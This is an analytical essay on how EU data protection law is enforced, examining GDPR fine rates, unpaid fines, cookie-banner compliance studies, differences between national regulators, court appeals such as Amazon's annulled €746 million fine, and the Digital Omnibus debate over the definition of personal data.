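A duty that someone is unable to meet is a different problem from enforcement overload, because a larger budget or a higher fine cannot make compliance possible. The society could, however, close its Facebook page, so the duty is impossible only for those who want to keep using Facebook. The Court may have intended some such pressure. Judging by the Advocates General's opinions, it hoped that small controllers would push large ones to take the law seriously.

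Lynskey accepts that this has partly worked. The campaign group noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that used Google and Facebook tools, arguing that they sent data to the United States illegally. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, responded that every website operator must examine whether it can use such a tool lawfully. But the operators have no real control over how the tools work. Lynskey would prefer regulators to act against whoever organises the whole system, as the Belgian authority did when it pursued an advertising industry body instead of thousands of websites.

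Controllers are also too varied to share an understanding of the rules. An energy regulator deals mainly with energy companies, which employ staff who know its requirements, while a data protection authority deals with charities, political parties, ministries, advertising networks and neighbours arguing over a smart doorbell. In 2019 the Irish regulator had to publicly reassure the General Post Office that the bins outside its premises did not breach the GDPR. The law also requires processing to be "fair", which probably means something different for a neighbour than for Meta, so no single piece of guidance can work for both.

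Courts have made exceptions where applying the law literally would be unworkable. The GDPR prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinions, sex life and a few other sensitive subjects, with some exceptions, none of which readily fits a search engine. Read literally, the ban would make Google's search engine illegal, because it constantly indexes pages containing such data. In GC and Others (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban did apply to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to act only when someone asks it to remove a link.

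This turned a prohibition into a right to make a request. Lynskey objects that it contradicts the wording and structure of the law to accommodate one company's business model. The US Supreme Court made the same kind of unpredictable exception for Yates in the case about undersized fish.

Lynskey argues that completeness and effectiveness are in tension in data protection law, but does not claim to have proved that completeness has made the law ineffective. Other possible causes include companies' information advantage over regulators, their market power, and difficult cooperation between national authorities. There is also no agreed measure of the law's success.

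Some of the evidence Lynskey cites fits the other causes better. Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and a Californian privacy law and found widespread non-compliance. For example, 85% of Europe's most visited websites kept tracking users who had opted out. Unlike the student society, the owners of those sites could have stopped. The argument that the duties are impossible to meet is convincing for small controllers that use other people's platforms, but nobody has measured how much of the non-compliance they account for.

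In *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, Gentile accepts that critics have a point about how hard it is to enforce so broad a law. But Gentile argues that many of their attacks mirror a wider movement against human rights, and that reformers could lose sight of what a fundamental right to data protection has achieved. Gentile cites as a warning a British bill, since abandoned, that made few references to fundamental rights and reduced data protection to a set of procedures. Gentile values the right because people can use it to scrutinise powerful bodies, in an exchange that continues from one dispute to the next. Examples include Google Spain and the two cases in which the Austrian activist Max Schrems persuaded the Court to strike down arrangements for sending data to the United States.

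An argument can be correct even if enemies of human rights also use it, so the rejoinder doesn't refute Lynskey's argument about impossible duties. But it does show the risk of narrowing the definitions carelessly. Under the Advocate General's test in Google Spain, Google might not have been a controller. Lynskey's suggestion that the legislature reconsider which duties fall on which controllers would preserve both of Gentile's victories.

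### The dispute over the definition since 2025

EU politicians have spent the past year arguing about the definition of personal data, which both Purtova and Lynskey would leave broad. The dispute is about pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and the original holder keeps the key. The GDPR's preamble treats such data as information about an identifiable person, but it was unclear whether that applied to someone who received only the coded version.

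The question reached the Court in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

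In September 2025 the Court held in EDPS v SRB that pseudonymised data can stop being personal for the recipient, a point that Wery (2025), in *Pseudonymisation*, considers key to interpreting the GDPR. The comments that the SRB sent to Deloitte remained personal data for the SRB, and the Court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position, not Deloitte's. To decide whether data are personal, the Court used essentially the same test as in Breyer, which depends on what a particular holder can realistically find out. The test that brought data under the law in Breyer could here exclude them for the recipient.

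Two months later the European Commission proposed changing the definition as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Data would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the people concerned, even if somebody else could identify them. The data also would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might identify those people. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said it was taking the Court's case law into account.

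There is a reasonable case for the change. A laboratory that receives coded samples and cannot trace them to patients can do those patients less harm than the hospital that holds the key, and it cannot answer their requests for access anyway. Exempting it would spare both the laboratory and the regulator some pointless work. Businesses also wanted simpler rules. Sweden's business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package went in entirely the wrong direction when member states backed away from simplification.

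Opponents thought the proposal would do more than clarify the definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS objected to it in a joint opinion of February 2026. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, counts the later removal of the new definition among the changes that preserve core safeguards in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026).

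In EDPS v SRB, the Court took a step towards making the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data, and the Board now works on the same basis. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes the Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means of identification each is reasonably likely to use. This test is difficult to apply to genetic data, because a relative's DNA may identify someone in a dataset even if no relative ever receives the dataset.

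The sentence about later recipients is harder to defend as a restatement of the case law. It would let an organisation ignore what the next holder could do with the data, even though organisations often pass data on. An organisation that decided it couldn't identify anyone would also have no GDPR duties for those data, so a regulator would have to disprove that claim before it could enforce anything.

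The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition in a draft of 20 February 2026. Several had considered it a "substantial change" to the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the replacement, a new article on pseudonymisation that would move the test of reasonably likely means from the preamble into the binding text. The Board would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. The opinion would not bind controllers or national authorities directly, but could eventually lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

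Member states' ambassadors failed to agree on a compromise on 7 October but settled their negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition, though observers disagree about how significant that is. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the outcome as a "relative" definition backed by the new article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, thinks the definition only appears unchanged, since the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Both descriptions are consistent with keeping the wording, because the Court had already made the definition depend partly on who holds the data.

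The Council's position would change much less about who must follow the law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would simplify the handling of excessive requests and change the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations. The Commission would also have to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. That is close to Lynskey's question, but the report itself would not change anyone's duties.

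None of this is law yet. In late October the European Parliament had more than 1,000 amendments before it and had not adopted a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027.

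## How often data protection breaches are punished

Data protection cases start in three main ways. Someone complains, an authority opens an investigation on its own initiative, or an organisation reports a data breach, meaning a leak, loss or theft of personal data. (The term is confusing, because a company can suffer a data breach without breaching the law, much as a burglar can get past decent locks.)

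### From complaint to outcome

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) gives totals for most stages of a case up to late 2023, using figures that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) collected from the national authorities. EDPB (2023) also counts decisions of every kind, and EDPB (2026), the Board's latest annual report, lists the 2025 fines. The best source on data breaches is the *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which the law firm DLA Piper compiles every January.

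| Stage | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Over 100,000 a year | Up to 2023 | European Commission |
| Data breach reports | 443 a day, or about 160,000 a year | Year to January 2026 | DLA Piper |
| Own-initiative investigations | Over 20,000 in all | May 2018 to late 2023 | European Commission |
| Complaints settled amicably | Over 20,000 in all | May 2018 to late 2023 | European Commission |
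| Decisions using any corrective power | About 6,750 in 24 countries | 2022 | EDPB |
| Fines | Over 6,680 in all | May 2018 to late 2023 | European Commission |
| Fines | 2,161 | 2025 | EDPB |

Most cases end at an early stage. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received just over 11,000 new cases in 2024, and only 2,673 of them progressed further, according to the Law Society's *DPC imposed fines of €652 million in 2024* (2025). Many complaints also end in a settlement that satisfies the complainant, without a ruling on who was right.

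An authority that finds against an organisation can issue a warning or a reprimand, order the organisation to change what it does, restrict or ban the data processing, or impose a fine. In cross-border cases up to November 2023, lead authorities issued about 1,500 draft decisions, most of which (990) led to a final decision that someone had broken the law.

Fines are becoming more common. Authorities issued about 1,200 a year on average up to late 2023, and nearly twice that in 2025.

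The typical complaint doesn't take very long. The European Commission reports median times from receipt to closure ranging from one month in Denmark to 12 months in the slowest countries. The averages in the EDPB figures are mostly higher because a few very long cases pull them up. Ireland's median, for example, is three months, and its average is five and a half. Both measures leave out complaints that are still open, so a five-year-old case doesn't affect them until it closes. The campaign group noyb, which has fought long cases against Meta, listed 890 cases on its website in October 2026, of which 408 were still pending.

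### What the 1.3% figure measures

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that 1.3% of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. A case here means either a complaint or an own-initiative investigation. The Commission's totals give much the same answer. Five and a half years of 100,000 complaints, plus 20,000 investigations, make 570,000 cases, and 6,680 fines are 1.2% of that.

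The 1.3% fine rate is calculated correctly, but its significance depends on how many of the other 98.7% of cases had merit. Several authorities told EU researchers that most of the complaints they receive are trivial and unfounded. Campaigners accuse regulators of idleness, which gives regulators a reason to say this, but the claim probably isn't entirely false. If half of the complaints had no merit, the fine rate among the remaining cases would be about 2.3%. If four-fifths had none, it would be about 5%, and 19 out of 20 cases with some merit would still have ended without a fine.

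The number of complaints can also change for reasons unrelated to how strict an authority is. The authority in the German state of Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026) attributes part of the increase to AI chatbots, which generate a ready-made complaint when users ask about a possible breach. If complaints rise and an authority fines the same number of companies as before, its fine rate falls.

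In 2022 Spain's data protection authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, a fine rate that noyb gives as 2.5%. In 2025 it received 30,931 complaints, according to *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection*, a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, and issued 324 fines, according to the EDPB. The number of fines fell by only a seventh, but the fine rate fell to about 1%, mainly because complaints roughly doubled.

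The 1.3% also leaves out every sanction except fines. The Spanish authority used its corrective powers in 774 decisions in 2022, about twice the number of fines it issued. Some orders are also more serious than a fine. In 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of personal data to China and ordered it to suspend the transfers if it didn't comply within six months. The order could cost TikTok more than the fine. The fine rate also doesn't reflect joint checks, such as one in 2025 in which 32 authorities examined how 764 organisations handled requests to delete data.

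Authorities told the EDPB that they typically fine organisations for serious or large-scale breaches, for refusing to cooperate, or for ignoring an earlier order. If a regulator uses graduated sanctions, a low fine rate might mean that its warnings work. But such a regulator should also issue many warnings, and about 6,750 corrective decisions of every kind is few for a year with more than 100,000 complaints.

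noyb contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spanish authorities issued in the same year. This is not a fair comparison. A speed camera detects the offence, measures it and photographs the number plate, and the ticket follows at a standard price. A data protection complaint is only an allegation, and the authority has to find out what the company did and whether the law allowed it. The figure of 3.7 million is also a count of tickets, which doesn't reveal what share of speeding drivers received one. A closer comparison would be with the tickets that police issue after residents write in about a neighbour who drives too fast, and there are presumably not many of those.

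noyb's complaint is more convincing for simple breaches, such as ignoring a person's request to see their data or showing an illegal cookie banner. Authorities could handle these in a standard way, and the EDPB already provides free software for checking websites.

### Billions in fines, mostly unpaid

Enforcement looks very different when measured in money. DLA Piper puts all fines up to January 2026 at €7.1 billion, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year. The total includes the UK, as well as some French fines under a separate electronic privacy law, and it may include fines that courts have since reduced or cancelled. More fines have followed, including one of €403 million on Google over location data, which DataAgenda reported in November 2026.

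The total amount fined is large despite the low fine rate because a small share of the fines accounts for most of the money. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so the largest companies can owe hundreds of millions of euros for a single breach. In 2025 Ireland issued four fines totalling €531 million, and France issued 84 totalling €487 million. Those 88 fines made up 4% of the year's fines and about 88% of the money. The other 2,073 averaged about €69,000, and the 542 that Slovakia issued averaged €865.

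An average risk of 1.3% therefore describes hardly anybody's situation. Nine of the ten largest fines under the GDPR were on big technology companies. *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024), by Ireland's budget watchdog, the Fiscal Council, lists eight fines that the Irish data protection authority imposed on Meta and its subsidiaries between August 2021 and May 2023, for a total of about €2.5 billion. A medium-sized online shop might reasonably have thought a fine was a remote possibility, but Meta could hardly have thought so.

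Fines are also much harder to collect than to impose. Over six years the Irish authority imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). A single fine on Meta, from March 2022, accounts for €17 million of that. The authority cannot legally collect a fine until a court has heard the company's appeal, and most of the large fines were under appeal. The authority said it considered none of them uncollectable. Even if every other country had collected all of its fines, more than half of the European total of €7.1 billion would still have been unpaid in January 2026.

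Delay alone weakens a fine only modestly. If a company earns 4% a year on the unpaid money and owes no interest on the fine, a four-year appeal reduces the fine's real cost by about 15%. A good chance of winning the appeal would reduce the expected cost much more.

### Whether companies comply

Collecting every fine would not prove that companies obey the law. The most pessimistic assessment of compliance is still the best known. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reports that none of the 26 studies in the review mentioned earlier found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy.

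A 2021 draft by Lancieri describes 22 studies, some with dismal results. More than 18 months after the GDPR took effect, the Irish authority checked the cookies and other tracking tools of 38 large organisations and found that 92% were not complying. Another study, of 27,000 popular websites, found that their use of outside technology vendors fell by 14.9% when the law took effect but returned to its old level by the end of 2018. One possible reason Lancieri mentions is that companies had become less afraid of enforcement.

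The claim that no study found a meaningful improvement sounds stronger than the evidence behind it. Most of the studies in the draft measured cookies and online tracking in roughly the first two years of the GDPR, when there was little enforcement. Authorities received more than 275,000 complaints in the first 18 months and issued 785 fines. A few studies didn't test compliance with the GDPR, including one that measured connections between internet providers and another that surveyed the websites of large American companies. Lancieri also classes four of the 22 studies as more favourable. One of these, covering 110,000 websites, estimated that the GDPR had reduced third-party tracking cookies by 12%, and whether that is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement. The review is good evidence that the GDPR started badly but weak evidence about later years, and Lancieri accepts that enforcement could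 improve as the law matures.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It tests compliance with one simple rule. A website that asks for consent to tracking must make refusing as easy as accepting, so a banner with an "accept" button and no way to refuse breaks the rule.

The researchers selected up to 500 websites from each of 30 countries, 11,364 in total, and used web archives to replay each site as it had looked at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Software then searched for a banner and classified its buttons. It found a banner at all 25 points on 2,479 sites. Of these, 73 (2.9%) let visitors either accept or reject in September 2018, and 760 (30.7%) did in September 2024.

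Regulators are probably part of the reason some cookie banners offer a reject option. Across 23 countries, the share of banners with that option correlated with the number of cookie cases the regulator had brought (0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62). These correlations can't establish the cause, since a country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and conscientious website owners.

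The timing of changes in France is more persuasive. At the end of December 2021, the French authority penalised Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Dimova and colleagues found 16% more compliant French sites by March 2022, and another 22% by September, after Google had announced a new banner. The two penalties therefore seem to have changed the behaviour of companies that the authority had never contacted. Guidance alone had much less effect, with no similar increase after the authority published its recommendation in January 2020 or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. The French results come from only 81 websites, so a couple of dozen site owners could account for most of the change.

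Website owners also responded to complaints before anyone had fined them. In May 2021, before filing formal complaints, noyb wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used the same company's banner software. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems, and a count of fines would include none of these corrections.

noyb's fine rates are a poor guide to which countries' websites comply with the cookie rule. In 2024, an average of 26% of cookie banners had a reject option in Slovakia, Bulgaria, Greece and Croatia, four of the five countries with the highest fine rates. The average was 33% in the six countries with the lowest fine rates, which include France and the Netherlands. Denmark had the highest share, 61%, although its authority has to leave fines to the courts. The comparison is crude because it covers few countries and only one rule, but it suggests that a regulator can get results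 without fining a large share of the organisations it investigates.

The cookie study has its own weaknesses. Its method found only about half of the banners that the researchers found by hand, so they treat its results as trends. A site with a reject button may still track people who click it. Toubiana also works for the French authority, and the study's findings are rather favorable to that authority's sanctions.

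### How weak enforcement has been

About 70% of the long-running banners still had no reject option in 2024, more than six years after the GDPR took effect. Anyone can check this by opening the page, so the authorities can't say the violations were hard to detect. Compliance could easily be worse for less visible duties, such as deleting old records on time.

The same study allows a rough estimate of an ordinary website's risk of facing a case. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cookie cases in a public database of European decisions, or about 48 a year over the period they studied. Their sample alone contained about 1,700 sites with a banner and no reject option in 2024. Even if all of those cases had concerned sites in the sample, each site's risk would have been below 3% a year. The sample is a tiny part of the European web, so the real risk must have been far smaller, unless the database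 is missing a very large number of cases. Breaches outnumbered cases by so much that this part of the law was in enforcement overload.

It is therefore fair to describe the enforcement that most companies have faced as weak, though the 1.3% figure is not the best evidence for this. Even so, compliance with the cookie rule was about ten times as common in 2024 as in 2018. The largest technology companies have had good reason to expect a fine, but enforcement against them is weak because years pass before they have to pay.

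## How evenly data protection law is enforced

Enforcement this weak could still be even-handed. The GDPR binds organisations in every member state with the same text, so one would hope for broadly similar results. noyb's fine rates for 2018 to 2023 don't look similar at all:

| Highest fine rates | Share of cases | Lowest fine rates | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | Netherlands | 0.03% |
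| Bulgaria | 4.19% | France | 0.10% |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | Poland | 0.18% |
| Greece | 2.65% | Finland | 0.21% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | Sweden | 0.25% |

Ireland had the second-lowest rate, at 0.26%. At face value, these figures mean that a case in Slovakia was more than 200 times as likely to end in a fine as one in the Netherlands.

### What counts as a case

The Slovak rate of 6.84% can be reconstructed from the authority's answers in the EDPB's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023). The authority received 3,242 complaints, opened 178 investigations of its own and issued 234 fines, so the rate is the number of fines divided by the 3,420 complaints and investigations combined. But under Slovak law, a complainant has to sign the complaint, give an address, identify the offender and the rights at stake, and supply evidence. An email without these presumably isn't counted.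 The authority has also reported different totals for the same year, telling the Board in 2021 that it had received 341 complaints in 2020, and in 2023 that it had received 542.

The Dutch fine rate depends on whether it is calculated from formal complaints or from a broader count of cases. According to the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2021), the Dutch authority received 4,723 formal complaints in 2020 but registered 24,640 "enforcement cases", a category that can include tips from the public. It issued seven fines that year, which is 0.15% of the complaints or 0.03% of the cases. The lower figure matches noyb's Dutch rate, so noyb may have used a similarly broad count.

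Sweden reported only its formal investigations to the Board, and it had 44 in 2020. It issued 14 fines that year, equal to 32% of those investigations or 0.6% of the 2,484 complaints it received. Sweden's fine rate is therefore far above Slovakia's or far below it, depending on whether fines are divided by investigations or by complaints.

Mass complaints also make complaint totals harder to compare. The French authority's own annual summary (CNIL, 2025) gives 15,350 complaints for 2024, adjusted for long series of complaints, while the National Law Review's *CNIL Publishes 2024 Annual Activity Report* gives 17,772.

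Dividing by staff instead of complaints avoids this problem, though it creates others. The figures below, for decisions in 2022 that used any corrective power, come from EDPB (2023):

| Country | Corrective decisions | Staff | Decisions per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 774 | 218 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 3,261 | 1,046 | 3.1 |
| France | 178 | 270 | 0.7 |
| Sweden | 67 | 105 | 0.6 |
| Poland | 36 | 259 | 0.1 |
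| Netherlands | 17 | 174 | 0.1 |

These figures do not show which authorities are most diligent, because a decision about an international advertising system takes far more work than one about a shop's security camera, and many authorities have staff who work on other laws. Still, the gap between Spain and the Netherlands is about 36 to one, and how either country counts complaints does not affect it. A large difference therefore remains, even though the 200-fold difference in fine rates is largely an artefact.

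### Billions in Ireland, hundreds of euros in Slovakia

Ireland has imposed 57% of the total value of fines since 2018 and eight of the ten largest, according to DLA Piper. Most authorities impose much smaller fines. Of all fines issued by May 2021, 76% were below €10,000 and only 2% were above €500,000. Slovakia's 234 fines totalled €515,000, an average of about €2,200.

The Irish authority leads the cases against Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and this explains much of Ireland's share. Seynaeve (2023) reports that 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland concern big technology companies (*GDPR poorly enforced against 'Big Tech', says Irish association*). An authority that simply worked through its complaints would spend most of its cross-border effort on big technology companies, whatever its view of them.

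The law ties the maximum fine to a company's revenue, so the size of the fines isn't evidence of unequal treatment either. Ireland's record fine of €1.2 billion on Meta was about 1% of the company's worldwide revenue for the previous year. The average Slovak fine in 2025, €865, would be about the same share for a business with revenue of €80,000.

Telling sensible priorities from favouritism would require looking at the cases that did not end in a fine. If an authority concentrates on large companies because they can harm more people, the cases it closes without action should mostly involve small breaches, and a large domestic company that did what TikTok did should be treated the same way. In 2022 the national authorities committed to prioritising cross-border cases of strategic importance, which is at least a stated reason for pursuing the largest platforms first.

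Small fines are harder to assess. When asked what normally leads to a fine, the Slovak authority listed breaches of the basic principles of data processing and of people's rights over their data. Those cover most of an ordinary business's obligations, so the list doesn't help predict who will be fined. By late 2023, offenders had challenged only 12 of the authority's decisions in court. This could be because officials prefer targets who won't fight. But Slovakia also has few multinational headquarters, so even an ideal regulator there would issue mostly small fines that aren't worth appealing, and the published totals don't show which explanation is right.

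National totals of fines can be misleading. Luxembourg's was the third highest in Europe in January 2026, at €746.56 million, but €746 million of that came from a single fine on Amazon. In 2025 Luxembourg issued six fines, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026).

### When other regulators disagree

In a cross-border case, the lead authority sends its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a vote, and the result binds the lead authority. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a direct test of consistency, because several regulators apply the same text to the same facts about the same company.

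The Board had issued 11 binding decisions by December 2023, two of them under an urgent procedure. That was fewer than one for every hundred draft decisions, so open disputes were rare, but they were heavily concentrated on Ireland's decisions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2023), a campaign group, calculated that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide investigations, because the other authorities wanted tougher action. The Board had overruled only one other country, once.

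That percentage covers a few decisions, probably the most contentious in Europe. Regulators have less reason to argue over a reprimand for a hotel chain than over Meta's business model. Even so, the objections all pointed in the same direction. GRC Report's *EU Data Protection Board Issues Annual Report Highlighting Major Fines & Enforcement* notes that the €1.2 billion fine on Meta followed a binding decision. noyb, which brought the complaints, says its two biggest cases against Meta both went through the Board before Ireland imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. Those two cases account for about 40% of the total value of fines Ireland has ever imposed.

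Other European regulators thus considered Ireland, the country with the largest total, too lenient. The same Irish campaigners found that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an amicable settlement, although the Board advises against settling cases that involve repeat offenders or large numbers of people. Ireland's authority, which oversees most of the American technology companies, kept proposing milder penalties than other regulators wanted. This counts against the view that Europe singles these companies out.

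The Board's votes have made regulators treat these companies more consistently, but they don't apply to domestic cases. If the Dutch authority decides not to fine a Dutch hospital, Spanish and German regulators cannot object.

### Fines in court

The Board's 2021 overview also covered the outcomes of fines that offenders challenged in national courts. The table lists the countries with the most decided cases and three smaller ones. The last row excludes Ireland, where a court must confirm every fine even if nobody appeals.

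| Country | Appeals decided | Annulled | Changed | Upheld | Share annulled or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 326 | 71 | 24 | 231 | 29% |
| Spain | 268 | 68 | 22 | 178 | 34% |
| Italy | 89 | 25 | 14 | 50 | 44% |
| Germany | 23 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| Austria | 14 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 57% |
| Belgium | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 89% |
| France | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| All countries reporting | 763 | 190 | 86 | 487 | 36% |

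Courts annulled or changed more than a third of the decisions they reviewed. Bulgaria and Italy reported more appeals against fines than fines, so their figures in the table must include other decisions. Leaving both countries out raises the share to 41%. But companies appeal when they think they can win. Authorities had issued about 2,200 fines by then, so even if every case in the table concerned a fine, courts had annulled or changed only about one in eight of them.

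Offenders are also more willing to appeal in some countries than in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* reports that offenders in Romania challenged all 26 decisions that found an infringement, compared with 23% in the Netherlands. When authorities lost, judges usually objected to the procedure, the choice to impose a fine, or its amount, and less often to the finding that someone had broken the law.

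The Amazon case followed that pattern on a very large scale. In July 2021 Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon for how it used customers' data to target advertising. A first court upheld the fine in March 2025 (CNPD, 2025), but the appeal court annulled it on 12 March 2026. The appeal judges still confirmed most of the violations, according to *Aperçu des mois de février et mars 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Amazon had lacked a sufficient legal basis for the processing and had not told people enough about it.

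The fine failed because the CNPD hadn't considered whether the breach was intentional or negligent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an authority may fine an offender only if it was one or the other. The bar for negligence is fairly low, since it is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. The CNPD's decision predated the ruling by more than two years, but the requirement still applied because the Court's interpretations of a law apply from the day the law takes effect.

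PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) describes another ground in the judgment that would have been enough by itself to overturn the fine. The CNPD had treated a fine as the normal consequence of a violation, without considering whether a reprimand or an order would be sufficient. The judges also removed a charge about the right to object to processing, because the CNPD had first raised it in the final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond.

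Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) presented the judgment as a victory for the company, while the regulator emphasised that the court had endorsed its approach "almost in its entirety" and that Amazon now complied (CNPD, 2026). Both accounts are right. By January 2026, seven and a half years after French campaigners first complained, Amazon had switched to asking users for consent, so the case did change what the company does. The judgment also wiped out about a tenth of the total value of fines that European data protection authorities had ever imposed, at least until the CNPD decides whether to impose a new penalty.

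The CNPD's loss on the question of negligence does little to show that the original fine was arbitrary, because no court had settled the point when the CNPD took its decision, and a careful regulator could have lost on it too. The failure to consider any alternative to a fine is more troubling. Luxembourg regarded fines as the rule, while the Dutch authority hardly ever imposed one under the same article of the same law.

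Judges in France, as well as Luxembourg, have started to ask these questions. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut a separate fine on an Amazon warehouse company from €32 million to €15 million.

### A common method for calculating fines

The Board has tried to make the amounts of fines more consistent. Its guidelines on calculating fines, finalised in May 2023, set out five steps. The authority counts the separate infringements, sets a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the legal maximum, and finally considers whether the total is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

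The starting amount matters most. For the more serious category of infringements, the legal maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority sets the starting amount at up to 10% of that maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium seriousness, and 20% to 100% for high seriousness. It can then reduce the starting amount for smaller companies, to as little as 0.2% of the original figure for the smallest.

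Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion commits a breach of medium seriousness. The maximum fine is €400 million, so the starting amount is between €40 million and €80 million. For a shop with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is €20 million and the starting amount is between €2 million and €4 million, which the authority could reduce to between €4,000 and €8,000. Having this method is better than having none, because a company can now see which step produced the amount and dispute it.

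It still leaves authorities a lot of room. If another authority regarded the large company's breach as highly serious, it could choose a starting amount from €80 million to €400 million, up to ten times the lowest figure for medium seriousness. The guidelines also apply only after an authority has decided to impose a fine, so they could not have done much to reduce the differences in how often authorities impose fines.

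It is unclear whether the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on fines have narrowed the differences in amounts. The average French fine in 2025 was about €5.8 million, thousands of times the Slovak average, but the offenders were too different for this comparison to show whether the guidelines worked. A proper test would give several authorities the same file, or compare fines for similar breaches before and after 2023. Germany's 18 data protection authorities adopted unified procedures for fines in June 2025, two years after the Board finished the guidelines, which may be a sign that the guidelines had not made fines consistent.

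### Differences with and without a reason

Some of the variation between countries is written into law. Denmark leaves fines to the courts, and Czech law bars the data protection authority from fining public bodies. Slovenia did not pass the legislation it needed to impose GDPR fines until 2023. In 2021, national deadlines for handling a complaint ranged from one month in Norway to as much as two years in Latvia, while Belgium, France, Germany and Ireland had none. These differences are public and don't depend on an official's opinion of the offender.

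A country can also reasonably prefer to warn first, as CMS suggests that Sweden does. France relied heavily on warnings too. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports that its head issued 168 formal notices in 2023, compared with 36 fines that year. By then CNIL had also introduced a simplified procedure for easy cases, which produced more than half of the year's sanctions. The number of fines in France rose from nine in 2020 to 84 in 2025, although the definition of personal data did not change.

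The Dutch record is harder to explain. Compact reports that the authority had limited capacity and chose to focus on high-impact investigations, such as the one into the Dutch tax office's wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud against thousands of parents. That is a good reason for issuing few fines in those years, but a less convincing one for later years, since the authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. Researchers who reviewed the authority's fines found no transparent process for setting them, according to noyb (2023).

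There is also no obvious justification for Ireland's repeated preference for milder penalties, since most other regulators looked at the same files and disagreed. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)357* (2024) records civil society groups' objections to "unjustified differences" in how countries handle complaints. These groups often file the complaints themselves, so they are well placed to notice such differences, but they also have a stake in the issue.

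Outsiders often can't find out why one authority fined an offender and another let a similar one go, though this doesn't prove that officials favour particular companies. The Amazon judgment may make fines easier to understand, because an authority in Luxembourg now has to explain why it chose a fine over a milder measure, but it puts much less pressure on authorities that seldom fine anyone.

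## Whether breadth or something else explains the record

In 2022 the Spanish data protection authority took about 36 times as many corrective decisions per employee as the Dutch one. Both apply the same definition of personal data, so the definition alone can't explain the difference. But a broad definition could still be hindering enforcement in both countries, keeping even the Spanish rate lower than it would otherwise be.

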